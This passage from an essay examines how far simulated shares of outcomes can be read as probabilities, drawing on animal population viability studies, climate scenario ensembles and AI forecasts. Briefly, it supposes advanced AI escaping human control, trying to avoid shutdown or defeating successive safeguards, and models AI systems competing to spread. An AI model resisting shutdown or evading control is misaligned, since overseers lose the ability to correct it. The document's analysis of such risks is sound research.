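With 30 years of population counts and a 30-year horizon, an estimated extinction risk of 5% is compatible with a true risk of 62%. Even a forecast within Fieberg and Ellner's limit is imprecise if the estimated risk is near 50%.

Real records can also be too short to predict extinction reliably. *Reliability of Absolute and Relative Predictions of Population Persistence* finds that predictions need several decades of data, mainly because short records give biased estimates of how much growth varies. The risk also depends on how crowding affects population growth, and Ginzburg, Ferson and Akcakaya say in *Reconstructibility of Density Dependence and the Conservative Assessment of Extinction Risks* that 10 or 20 years of counts are too few to estimate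 that effect precisely.

### A test on 21 populations

Brook, O'Grady and colleagues (2000), in *Predictive accuracy of population viability analysis in conservation biology*, tested the forecasts against what happened. They collected long-term studies of 21 populations (8 bird, 11 mammal, 1 reptile and 1 fish). For each population, they used the first half of the record to set up models in five software packages, ran 500 simulations per model, and compared the results with the second half.

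Only one of the 21 populations went extinct, so the researchers tested forecasts of decline instead. For each population, they found the size it had a 50% chance of falling below in the simulations, then checked whether the real population had fallen below it. If the forecasts are right, about half of the populations should fall below their thresholds. The researchers repeated the check for other levels of risk.

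| Predicted risk of falling below the threshold | Expected number of populations | Actual number, across the five packages |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.9 | 16 to 19 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 8 to 11 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 1 to 4 |

One package couldn't model the fish, so its expected numbers are slightly lower. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Brook and colleagues call the predictions "surprisingly accurate".

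This is good evidence for moderate risks but weak evidence for small ones. With one package, 4 of the 21 populations (19%) fell below the 10% threshold, almost double the prediction, but chance could explain the difference. The paper describes the forecasts as slightly pessimistic overall, but at the 10% level four of the five packages predicted too few declines. Distinguishing a 1% risk from a 2% risk would take about a thousand populations. The five packages don't increase the sample, because they all forecast the same animals.

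In *The use and abuse of population viability analysis* (2001), Coulson, Mace and colleagues replied that Brook's team got its good result because of a bias in its choice of studies. Brook's team had required at least 10 years of data, detailed enough to build a model, so a population that vanished before anyone had studied it for a decade couldn't qualify. The team acknowledged that its sample focused on surviving species. Coulson and his co-authors argued that forecasts are accurate only when the data are extensive and reliable, and when survival and breeding rates either keep the same pattern or change predictably.

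Brook and colleagues had similarly warned that large changes in these rates would make the predictions questionable and that modellers may overlook catastrophes. For example, a forecast for the foxes based on data from the island's crowded years, which included no outbreak of mange, would have missed the outbreak that killed most of the cubs.

A set of forecasts can also be right on average while each one is badly wrong. Suppose a model gives each of 20 populations a 50% risk of decline, but ten have a 10% risk and the other ten a 90% risk. About ten will decline, as predicted, although every forecast was off by 40 percentage points. Ellner and others made this objection in 2002. According to Hakoyama, they accepted that the predictions for the 21 populations were about right on average, but found the intervals for individual species too wide to be useful. Brook's team answered that the method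 was still the most transparent quantitative tool available. That is a good reason to prefer it to a guess, but it doesn't make the forecasts for individual species precise.

### When a single forecast can be precise

In 2007 Holmes and others used more than 100 records of 20 years each and reported much narrower intervals for many vertebrates. The median volatility of these populations was 0.08, while the studies with the widest intervals had typically assumed 0.3 to 0.7. Ellner, who had argued that the intervals were wide, then worked with Holmes on the 2008 commentary instead of exchanging replies.

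They found that both sides were right. When the estimated risk is between 25% and 75%, the interval still covers most of the range from 0 to 100%, even at low volatility. But estimates in that middle range are less common at low volatility, because the population's path is easier to predict.

The next table shows the results of applying their method to 25 yearly counts of a population that has been shrinking by about 10% a year. The threshold is a tenth of the population's current size. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

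| Horizon | Volatility 0.08 | Volatility 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | under 0.01% (under 0.01%) | 7% (0.4–42%) |
| 20 years | 22% (0.5–85%) | 49% (4–96%) |
| 50 years | over 99.9% (98–100%) | 97% (19–100%) |

At the lower volatility, the forecast is precise for 10 years and for 50, but nearly useless for 20. A population shrinking at this rate reaches the threshold after about 23 years, so a small error in the estimated rate can change whether the forecast has it crossing by year 20. By year 50 it will almost certainly have crossed, provided the decline continues at the same rate. The interval doesn't account for the chance that the rate changes, for instance if people protect the habitat or a new predator arrives. Ellner and Holmes themselves consider forecasts of 25 to 100 years problematic if they include only ordinary yearly variation.

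Hakoyama later derived intervals that also allow for uncertainty about the volatility, and likewise found that limited data can be enough if the risk is very low or very high. Hakoyama applied the method to the Japanese eel, using two 64-year series of national catches. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) lists the eel as endangered because its numbers have declined, but the estimated extinction probabilities are far below the IUCN's thresholds for threatened species, and their intervals are narrow. The two findings are compatible because a large population can shrink for a long time without being close to extinction. However, the calculation assumes that the past trend continues and that catches track the number of eels, though catches also depend on how much people fish.

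The dispute has practical consequences for the IUCN's Red List of threatened species. Hakoyama (2026) points out in *Can extinction risk be reliably estimated even with limited data?* that if nobody can estimate extinction probabilities with useful precision, there is less reason to set conservation priorities by them.

### Ranking options

Some biologists would use the simulations only to compare options. The fox model supports this approach. Its 99% share doesn't match the real population, but raising cub survival helped at least as much as raising adult survival at every step in the table, and both helped more than raising yearling survival. In two other models, the survival of the young also mattered most. All three models describe the same fox population, so they aren't fully independent, but the ranking has more support than the 99% share.

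Ranking options often takes less data than estimating the risk of each, because an error that affects them all equally can leave the order unchanged. *Reliability of Absolute and Relative Predictions of Population Persistence* finds that ten years of counts are sometimes enough to rank populations by risk, but that some conditions consistently produce backward rankings.

A ranking of policies can reverse in the same way. In the safety-margin model, a policy that halves the volatility helps an improving society but harms a declining one. A modeller who gets the sign of the drift wrong would therefore recommend the wrong policy, and running more simulations would not correct the error.

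Rankings also aren't enough to decide how much to spend. Brook and colleagues argue that conservation managers need to know the size of the risk too, to judge whether an expensive programme is worth its cost. Halving the risk is worth much more if it falls from 40% to 20% than from 0.4% to 0.2%.

### What forecasts for humanity lack

Biologists knew something was wrong with the 99% figure because the foxes were still there. Human survival is a much weaker test of a moderate forecast. Humanity would have an 88% chance of surviving a period if the true risk were 12%, and a 99% chance if it were 1%, so survival would favour the lower figure only slightly. Brook's team avoided this problem by combining 21 cases, but humanity is a single case. The selection that Coulson's team objected to is also unavoidable here, because only a surviving species can keep records of its own past.

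Many of the rates are also unmeasured. Brilliantova's team could count the tagged cubs that survived the winter. No comparable records exist for the bow-tie model, because nobody has observed a series of attempts by advanced AI to escape human control. Models of societal collapse have better data on births, harvests and forests, but not on how the relationships among them would change during a worldwide collapse.

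The forecast horizons are also long compared with the records. The recalibration of World3 used about 50 years of data, which would support a forecast of 5 to 10 years under Fieberg and Ellner's rule. The rule comes from a simple model of animal populations and may not transfer exactly, but forecasts to 2100 go far beyond that limit. A very high or low estimated risk could still have a narrow interval, as for the eel, if the underlying trend stayed the same, but forecasts about advanced AI usually assume that the trend will change.

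The share of simulated futures that end in utopia is even harder to check. People disagree about what a utopia is, whereas biologists can agree on what it means for a population to fall below 10 foxes. If a utopia has to last to count as one, nobody can confirm it on the day it begins. There are also no past utopias from which to estimate how often they fail.

Intermediate events such as famines, epidemics, large power failures and serious cyberattacks are more promising because they happen often enough to count. A modeller could forecast them over a few years for many countries or companies. Suppose a model gives each of 200 countries a 10% risk of some event in the next five years. If the model is right and the events are independent, the event should usually occur in 12 to 28 countries. A total of 50 would be strong evidence against the model. Brook and colleagues could treat their populations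 as independent because the studies had little overlap in place or period, but neighbouring countries share droughts, wars and trade, so 200 countries may provide far fewer than 200 independent tests.

The same approach works for parts of a larger model. Engineers can measure how often a shutdown procedure fails in trials, and forecasters can predict next year's AI test results and compare their predictions with the actual scores. Trials with today's systems may not represent a more capable system that is trying to avoid shutdown, just as observations of foxes in ordinary years didn't show what mange would do.

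The step from an intermediate event to extinction remains untested, even for most of the animals. Twenty of Brook's 21 populations survived, so the test mainly concerned declines. Small populations face dangers that matter less to large ones, such as inbreeding and a run of unlucky deaths, and the simulated foxes declined faster once fewer than about 200 remained. The step to extinction is also untested in a model of humanity. If tests confirm a 10% chance of some disaster, but the chance that it leads to extinction could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the extinction risk is between 0.01% and 1%, and more tests of the disaster forecast would not narrow that range.

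## Decide what the share supports and how to report it

A model of human extinction can pass every test researchers can run and still include a final step that nobody has observed. Some researchers would use what they learn from the model about causes and ignore the percentage. Others say that people who have to act need a probability, even a poor one.

### Insight instead of numbers

Energy modellers had this argument decades ago. *Modeling for insights, not numbers* (Huntington, Weyant and Sweeney, 1982) reports a complaint that preoccupation with detailed results had kept large computer models from influencing important decisions. Stanford University had created its Energy Modeling Forum in 1976, partly in response. The forum's first seven studies covered subjects such as the world oil market and the economic effects of energy shocks, and the paper uses a simplified framework to explain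 the lessons of each.

The best argument for this approach is that a mechanism often still holds when changed assumptions alter the share. In the safety-margin model, extra drift always raises the good share, although the gain from an extra percentage point of drift ranges from almost nothing to 12 points. But World3's builders presented overshoot and collapse as a general pattern, and a 10% change to three inputs removed it. Claims about patterns therefore need the same sensitivity analysis as percentages. Huntington's *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights* also recommends testing models against a past period where possible.

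Thompson and Smith (2019) argue in *Escape from model-land* that anyone who reads simulation frequencies as real-world probabilities is making an unstated expert judgement that the model's structure is perfect. They call the world inside the simulations "model-land" and describe two ways out of it.

One way is to make many forecasts and compare them with what happens, as weather forecasters do. This also shows how far ahead a model is useful. Today's weather models could run for a simulated year, but their forecast for this date next year would be less informative than historical temperatures for the date. Likewise, the fact that a computer can run a simulation to 2100 is no evidence that its results for 2100 mean anything.

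The other way, for questions with too few outcomes for such a test, is to have experts state how far they trust the model. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, did this in 2013. It took the range that covered the middle 90% of model results for temperature in 2100 and judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it, which raised the chance of a result outside the range from 10% to about 33%. Such a correction matters most at the edges of what a model produces, where extinction and utopia usually lie.

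A modeller can make the same adjustment with a short formula:

probability = w × share + (1 − w) × q

Here w is the chance that the model is good enough for the question, and q is the modeller's estimate of the probability of catastrophe if it isn't. Suppose 12% of runs end in catastrophe and w is 70%. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 8.7% if q is 1%, and 23.4% if q is 50%. When the share is very small, the result depends almost entirely on the modeller's judgement of w and q. If one run in a million ends in catastrophe, w is 99% and q is 1%, the overall probability is about one in 10,000, and the simulation accounts for only about 1% of that.

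### Possible futures

The philosophers Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav have argued that climate simulations mainly support claims about what could happen, and seldom claims about how probable it is. A claim that an outcome is possible doesn't depend on how many runs produced it, so grid spacing and input weights can't distort the claim. One run that produces a bad case may be enough for a planner who wants to know whether a dam or a bank could survive it.

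Betz adds that a run shows a real possibility only if its outcome is consistent with everything else that people know, because models contain assumptions that their builders know to be false. Some runs of the deforestation model don't meet this condition, because energy use in them grows by 41% a year for most of a century and reaches the Sun's entire output.

The absence of an outcome from the simulations also does little to show that it can't happen. Thompson and Smith point out that before the crisis of 2007–08, many central banks used economic models without a financial sector, which may have made it impossible for those models to produce a banking collapse.

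Knowing that an outcome is possible also does little to help a government decide how to spend a limited budget, because extinction and lasting prosperity are both possible in most of the models discussed so far.

### The dispute over withholding probabilities

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that policymakers can't judge how serious a danger is without probabilities. He argued that if experts don't supply them, readers will invent their own. Suppose a report lists warming of 2, 3 and 5°C without probabilities. Without the scientists' judgment of how likely each outcome is, one planner might treat the three as equally likely, which gives 5°C a one-third chance, and another might plan for 3°C and ignore 5°C.

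Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that future emissions, unlike many events in the natural sciences, depend on human choices and have no frequencies to measure. They feared that expert probabilities would carry false authority and hide the uncertainty. *Using large ensembles of climate change mitigation scenarios for robust insights* (Guivarch, Le Gallic and colleagues, 2022) still describes the question as strongly debated.

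The AI 2027 forecast led to a similar exchange. Its critic titotal advised people to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and not to base life decisions on a poor model. One published reply accepts much of the technical criticism but argues that doing nothing is also a bet, usually based on an unstated model in which little changes. It adds that in AI governance there may be no plan that suits every timeline. Someone who expects human-level AI within a few years might join a government now, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. The reply also points out that many reactions to AI 2027, such as saving less for a few years, would do limited harm if the forecast turned out wrong.

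The reply is right that nobody can act without some assumption about the future, but that doesn't make the forecast's median a better assumption than a rough one, such as "possibly within ten years". The median moved by roughly three to five years when the team later improved its model, and most of the decisions defended in the reply would also make sense under the rough assumption.

Often a decision depends only on whether the probability of catastrophe is above a break-even value. Suppose a safeguard costs 2 units, a catastrophe would cost 100, and the safeguard would halve its probability. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability is above 4%. If all the defensible inputs and structures give shares between 8% and 40%, the buyer doesn't need to choose among them, unless something outside the model could plausibly bring the probability below 4%. If they give shares between 1% and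 40%, somebody has to judge whether the probability is above 4%. Schneider's argument is strongest in this second case, because the modellers usually know more about the model's weaknesses than the buyer does.

### How modellers adjust their own results

Lifland's forecasts from December 2025 show how large such judgements can be. With his inputs, the new AI Futures model gave a median of late 2030 for an automated coder, an AI system that could replace a company's entire programming staff. His own forecast was mid-2032. (The model's 2032 date is for a different milestone, the superhuman coder.) He chose a later date than the model's mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, which the model doesn't treat separately. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident of an automated coder from 2062 to 2085.

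He adjusted the next stage in the opposite direction. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks, arrived within three years of the automated coder in 43% of the model's runs. Lifland raised this to 60%. The model leaves out AI speeding up computer chip design and production or the wider economy, and he thought such speedups could make a substantial difference within a year or so. He raised the figure for arrival within one year only from 26% to 30%.

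It would therefore be wrong to report 60% as the model's estimate or 43% as Lifland's opinion. The 17-point gap comes entirely from considerations outside the simulation, so no one can check it by rerunning the code. Lifland published the list of adjustments he considered, so others can at least dispute them one by one.

He had made the same kind of correction to the older model, which gave a date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. He forecast 2030 instead, and later thought that date looked more accurate. This supports allowing for unknown errors, but it is a single case, and he was judging his own forecast before the outcome was known.

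His colleague Kokotajlo instead mostly deferred to the new model. His intuition was that full automation of coding was less than five years away, but he moved his forecast later because of the model's results, while still giving his intuition some weight. Readers can tell whether a forecaster corrected a simulation or deferred to it only if he publishes both the simulation's result and his own estimate.

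### Compare policies and find where the answer flips

A modeller can often compare policies without deciding how likely catastrophe is. In the safety-margin model, suppose a government can afford either a policy that raises drift by one percentage point a year or one that cuts volatility from 0.2 to 0.1. The table gives the good share under each policy, calculated from the model's formula with both thresholds at 1.

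| Drift without a policy | No policy | Raise drift | Halve volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2% | 27% | 38% | 2% |
| −1% | 38% | 50% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| +1% | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| +2% | 73% | 82% | 98% |

Raising drift helps in every row. Halving the volatility is better than raising drift only if the society is already improving fast enough. The better policy changes at the starting drift where both give the same share. For a starting drift of m, k in the formula is 2(m + 0.01)/0.2² if drift is raised and 2m/0.1² if volatility is halved. These are equal when m is a third of a percentage point a year, where both policies give a good share of 66%.

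The government now needs to know only whether drift is above 0.33%. A century of records leaves an error of about 2 percentage points in the estimate of drift, so the data may not be enough to tell. The government can still compare how much it could lose by choosing wrongly. In the table, raising drift is at most 16 points worse than halving the volatility, while halving the volatility can be 38 points worse than raising drift. This favours raising drift, without assigning probabilities to the rows. The result still depends on which rows are included. If drift were certainly above 0.5%, halving the volatility would always be better.

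Some theoretical models give only flip points. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies families of AI systems that compete to spread and that people may help to restore after a failure. An AI family gives up some growth by helping people, but it can gain overall if people preferentially restore the systems that helped them.

When restoration is the only help people provide, Lo and Zhao find two critical values, one for how accurately people identify helpful systems and one for how well systems restore themselves. If people's accuracy is too low, natural selection favours no helpfulness, even among systems that can't restore themselves. If systems are too good at restoring themselves, it favours none even when people identify the helpful ones perfectly. Lo and Zhao also show that selection can favour some helpfulness but too little for humans to survive.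 These results don't give a probability of extinction, but they suggest measuring people's accuracy and systems' ability to restore themselves. The critical values hold only if the model's structure is roughly right, so they need testing against rival structures as much as a share does.

### Scenario discovery

When a model has many inputs, one flip point isn't enough, because a policy may fail only under a combination of conditions. Scenario discovery searches a large set of runs for those combinations. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, describe it as a quantitative method that defines scenarios as sets of futures in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals. They evaluated its results through behavioural experiments and interviews with decision-makers.

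The modeller picks a policy, defines failure, samples the uncertain inputs widely and runs the model. A search program then looks for a "box", a set of limits on a few inputs that encloses many failures and few successes. The Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), a common one, starts with all the runs. At each step it cuts a thin slice from one end of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of failures. Regression trees are an alternative.

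In their 2010 paper on the method, Bryant and Lempert judge a box by three standards. Coverage is the fraction of all failures that are inside the box. Density is the fraction of runs inside the box that fail. The third standard is whether people can understand the box, which usually means limiting only two or three inputs.

The earlier example with a capability score g and a safety score s, each between 0 and 1, shows the trade-off. A catastrophe occurs when g exceeds s.

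| Box | Part of all runs | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| g above 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| g above 0.3 and s below 0.7 | 49% | 82% | 84% |
| g above 0.5 and s below 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 100% |

The third box is better than the second on both measures because it uses both inputs. The last box contains only catastrophes but misses half of them. A regulator who wants an early warning might prefer the third, and one who needs grounds for an emergency shutdown might prefer the last.

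Density is a share of runs, so it depends on how the modeller sampled the inputs. If capability ranged only from 0.4 to 0.6, the third box's density would fall from 84% to 71%. The last box's density would stay at 100%, because every combination of inputs inside it leads to catastrophe, however common that combination is. When nobody knows the input probabilities, findings like this are the safest to report.

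Uncertain Futures' *Scenario discovery* lists applications in climate policy, water management and agent-based modelling. The method can't find a failure pathway that the model is unable to produce.

### Five million climate futures

In *Robust abatement pathways to tolerable climate futures require immediate global action*, Lamontagne, Reed and colleagues (2019) simulated 5.2 million futures to separate human choices from uncertainty. They improved an existing model that links the climate to the world economy, then ran it with different assumptions, including those about population, technology and climate sensitivity (the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air).

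Their main finding was that, despite the wide uncertainty, the growth rate of emission cuts had the largest influence on long-term warming. Rapid early cuts were very expensive and did little to reduce near-term warming, but they largely determined the warming that later generations would experience. A simulation with a short horizon would have included most of the cost and little of the benefit.

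Tufts University's press release *Few pathways to an acceptable climate future without immediate action* (2019) instead began with a count, reporting that few of the more than 5 million simulated futures avoided severe warming. That count doesn't measure a risk, because the speed of emission cuts is a choice. If the researchers had simulated more futures with slow cuts, a smaller share would have avoided severe warming, even though the climate and the available policies would have been the same.

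The share is more useful when the policy is fixed and only the things people can't choose vary. For example, Future Hindsight's *Achieving Tolerable Climate*, the web page for an interview with Lamontagne, says that the world must reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2030 to have at least a 50% chance of a tolerable climate and economy. A reader can compare that chance with the chance if the world reaches net zero later.

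Even this version depends on conditions. *Climate study warns of vanishing safety window* (Leahy, 2019) reports that the 2030 date assumes that the world spends no more than 3% of its yearly output on cutting emissions, that nobody removes carbon from the air or uses other forms of geoengineering, and that climate sensitivity is at the median level or higher. The press release instead describes the same date as achievable if climate sensitivity is relatively low. Because the two accounts conflict on climate sensitivity, a reader who saw only one would misjudge how demanding the target is.

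Glen Peters, a climate researcher in Norway, questioned the exclusion of carbon removal. He told Leahy that nearly all the IPCC's scenarios for limiting warming to 2°C had relied on large-scale removal. He said removal might prove unfeasible, but asked whether cutting global emissions to zero by 2030 was any more feasible. Lamontagne and his colleagues considered reliance on unproven removal an irresponsible gamble. The two sides disagree about which assumption to accept, and the 5.2 million runs can't resolve this because they all exclude carbon removal.

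Bossy (2025) describes a later project that also produced several million futures, by combining many emissions pathways with 1,500 versions of a climate model. All its temperature pathways stay below 2°C by design, because the project aims to find which emissions are compatible with safe limits. The 100% share of runs below 2°C therefore results from the researchers' design and can't be read as the probability of staying below 2°C.

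### Sets of scenarios from many models

The IPCC also collects scenarios from many research teams. Guivarch and colleagues warn against treating the median of the collection as a central forecast, as readers often do, because using the raw distribution implicitly assumes that every scenario is equally probable. The teams submit whatever they have studied, so popular assumptions and prolific teams appear more often. Users of Scenario Compass, an open database of such scenarios, are told not to infer probabilities from the number or frequency of scenarios.

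Bias in the collection can also reverse a conclusion. Guivarch and colleagues note that only the more optimistic models tend to report ways of meeting the strictest climate targets. Suppose meeting a 2°C target costs 1% of world output in one model and 4% in another, while a 1.5°C target costs 2% in the first model and cannot be met in the second. The average reported cost is then 2.5% for 2°C and 2% for 1.5°C, so the stricter target looks cheaper, even though it costs more in the only model that can meet it.

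Beath, Smith and colleagues, in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, measured how much the weights matter. They give each scenario a weight of

R × Q / D

where R is its relevance to the question, Q is its quality, and D rises with its similarity to other scenarios. A near-duplicate therefore counts for less. They applied the method to 97 IPCC scenarios that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Adjusting for similarity moved the median date for net zero greenhouse gas emissions from 2098 to 2088. Among the 50 scenarios that actually reach net zero this century, the date moved only from 2071 to 2068, and the median date for net zero carbon dioxide changed by less than a year.

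The ten-year shift came from the weights alone, since the scenarios were the same. The new date isn't the true one either, because the weights measure variety, not likelihood. The comparison still shows that a policymaker can rely on the carbon dioxide date without worrying much about duplicates, but should be careful with the greenhouse gas date.

When experts don't agree on any single probability distribution, which Marangoni (2021) calls deep uncertainty, Guivarch and colleagues suggest looking for strategies that perform well in most scenarios or avoid the worst outcomes. Avoiding the worst outcomes is easier to defend, because counting the scenarios where a strategy performs well brings back the weights that the method was supposed to avoid. A search for the worst outcome doesn't depend on how many scenarios lead to it, as long as someone has included the worst case.

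Guivarch and colleagues also advise analysts to agree on the purpose with the people who will use the results, check that the collection suits it, and report any biases they find. Scenario Compass' *Guided Exploration* lets users set their own limits for feasibility and sustainability, then shows how the requirements for limiting warming to 1.5°C change. Stricter limits lead to faster near-term emissions cuts and less reliance on carbon removal.

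### A reporting procedure

A modeller who publishes a share can make it much harder to misread by taking five steps.

1. State the question, the horizon and the definition of each outcome. Give the shares of catastrophes, good outcomes and undecided runs together, and say whether reaching a good outcome ends the danger.
2. Give the range across inputs and across model structures. Report rival structures separately before combining them, and publish the weights if you do combine them. Keep Monte Carlo error apart from this range, since it is usually far smaller.
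3. Name the two or three assumptions that move the result most, with the share each one produces at its low and high values. If a plausible value flips the conclusion, say so next to the headline figure.
4. Separate the model's output from your own judgement. Give both numbers if they differ, with the reasons for the change. If you don't believe either number is a probability of the real event, say what else the model is for.
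5. Publish the code, the inputs and the results of the runs. The IPCC did this for many of the headline figures in its special report on 1.5°C of warming, and outsiders' work on the AI 2027 code shows why it helps.

The 12.8% estimate for losing control over AI, published with a narrow 90% interval, can serve as an example. A more defensible version would be:

A model of six ways that people could lose control of advanced AI by 2070 gives a chance of about 13% using the researchers' estimates. The chance is 4% if all the estimates are optimistic and 30% if all are pessimistic, and it could reach 38% if safeguards tend to fail together.

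A second sentence should add that most of the estimates are inferences from published sources and that the model covers only the six threats. The new version drops the narrow interval, which holds only if errors in the inputs are unrelated. It also leaves out the opposite extreme, a chance of zero, because an AI that can defeat one safeguard is more likely than usual to defeat the next.

If a newspaper has room for only one result, "between 4% and 30%, depending on the assumptions" is more informative than 12.8% and takes only a few more words. Journalists are more likely to print the range if the modeller puts it in the abstract, where they will look for a number.

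### When not to quote a share

Thompson and Smith list signs that modellers have lost sight of the real world, such as assuming that nothing can happen that the model is unable to simulate. Readers usually can't see how a modeller thinks, but they can look for these problems in a published share:

- The percentage has no end date, or the text never defines "collapse", "extinction" or "utopia".
- Runs that reached no outcome have disappeared from the count, or the modeller has counted them as failures without saying so.
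- The only margin of error comes from the number of runs, or from drawing every input independently.
- The share averages over a grid or a collection of scenarios, and nobody explains why each should count equally.
- Policies that people could choose are mixed with events they can't control.
- The percentage comes from one version of the model and the date from another.
- All the tests used the same equations.
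- The author calls the model illustrative but gives advice that depends on the number.
- Outsiders can't obtain the inputs or run the code.
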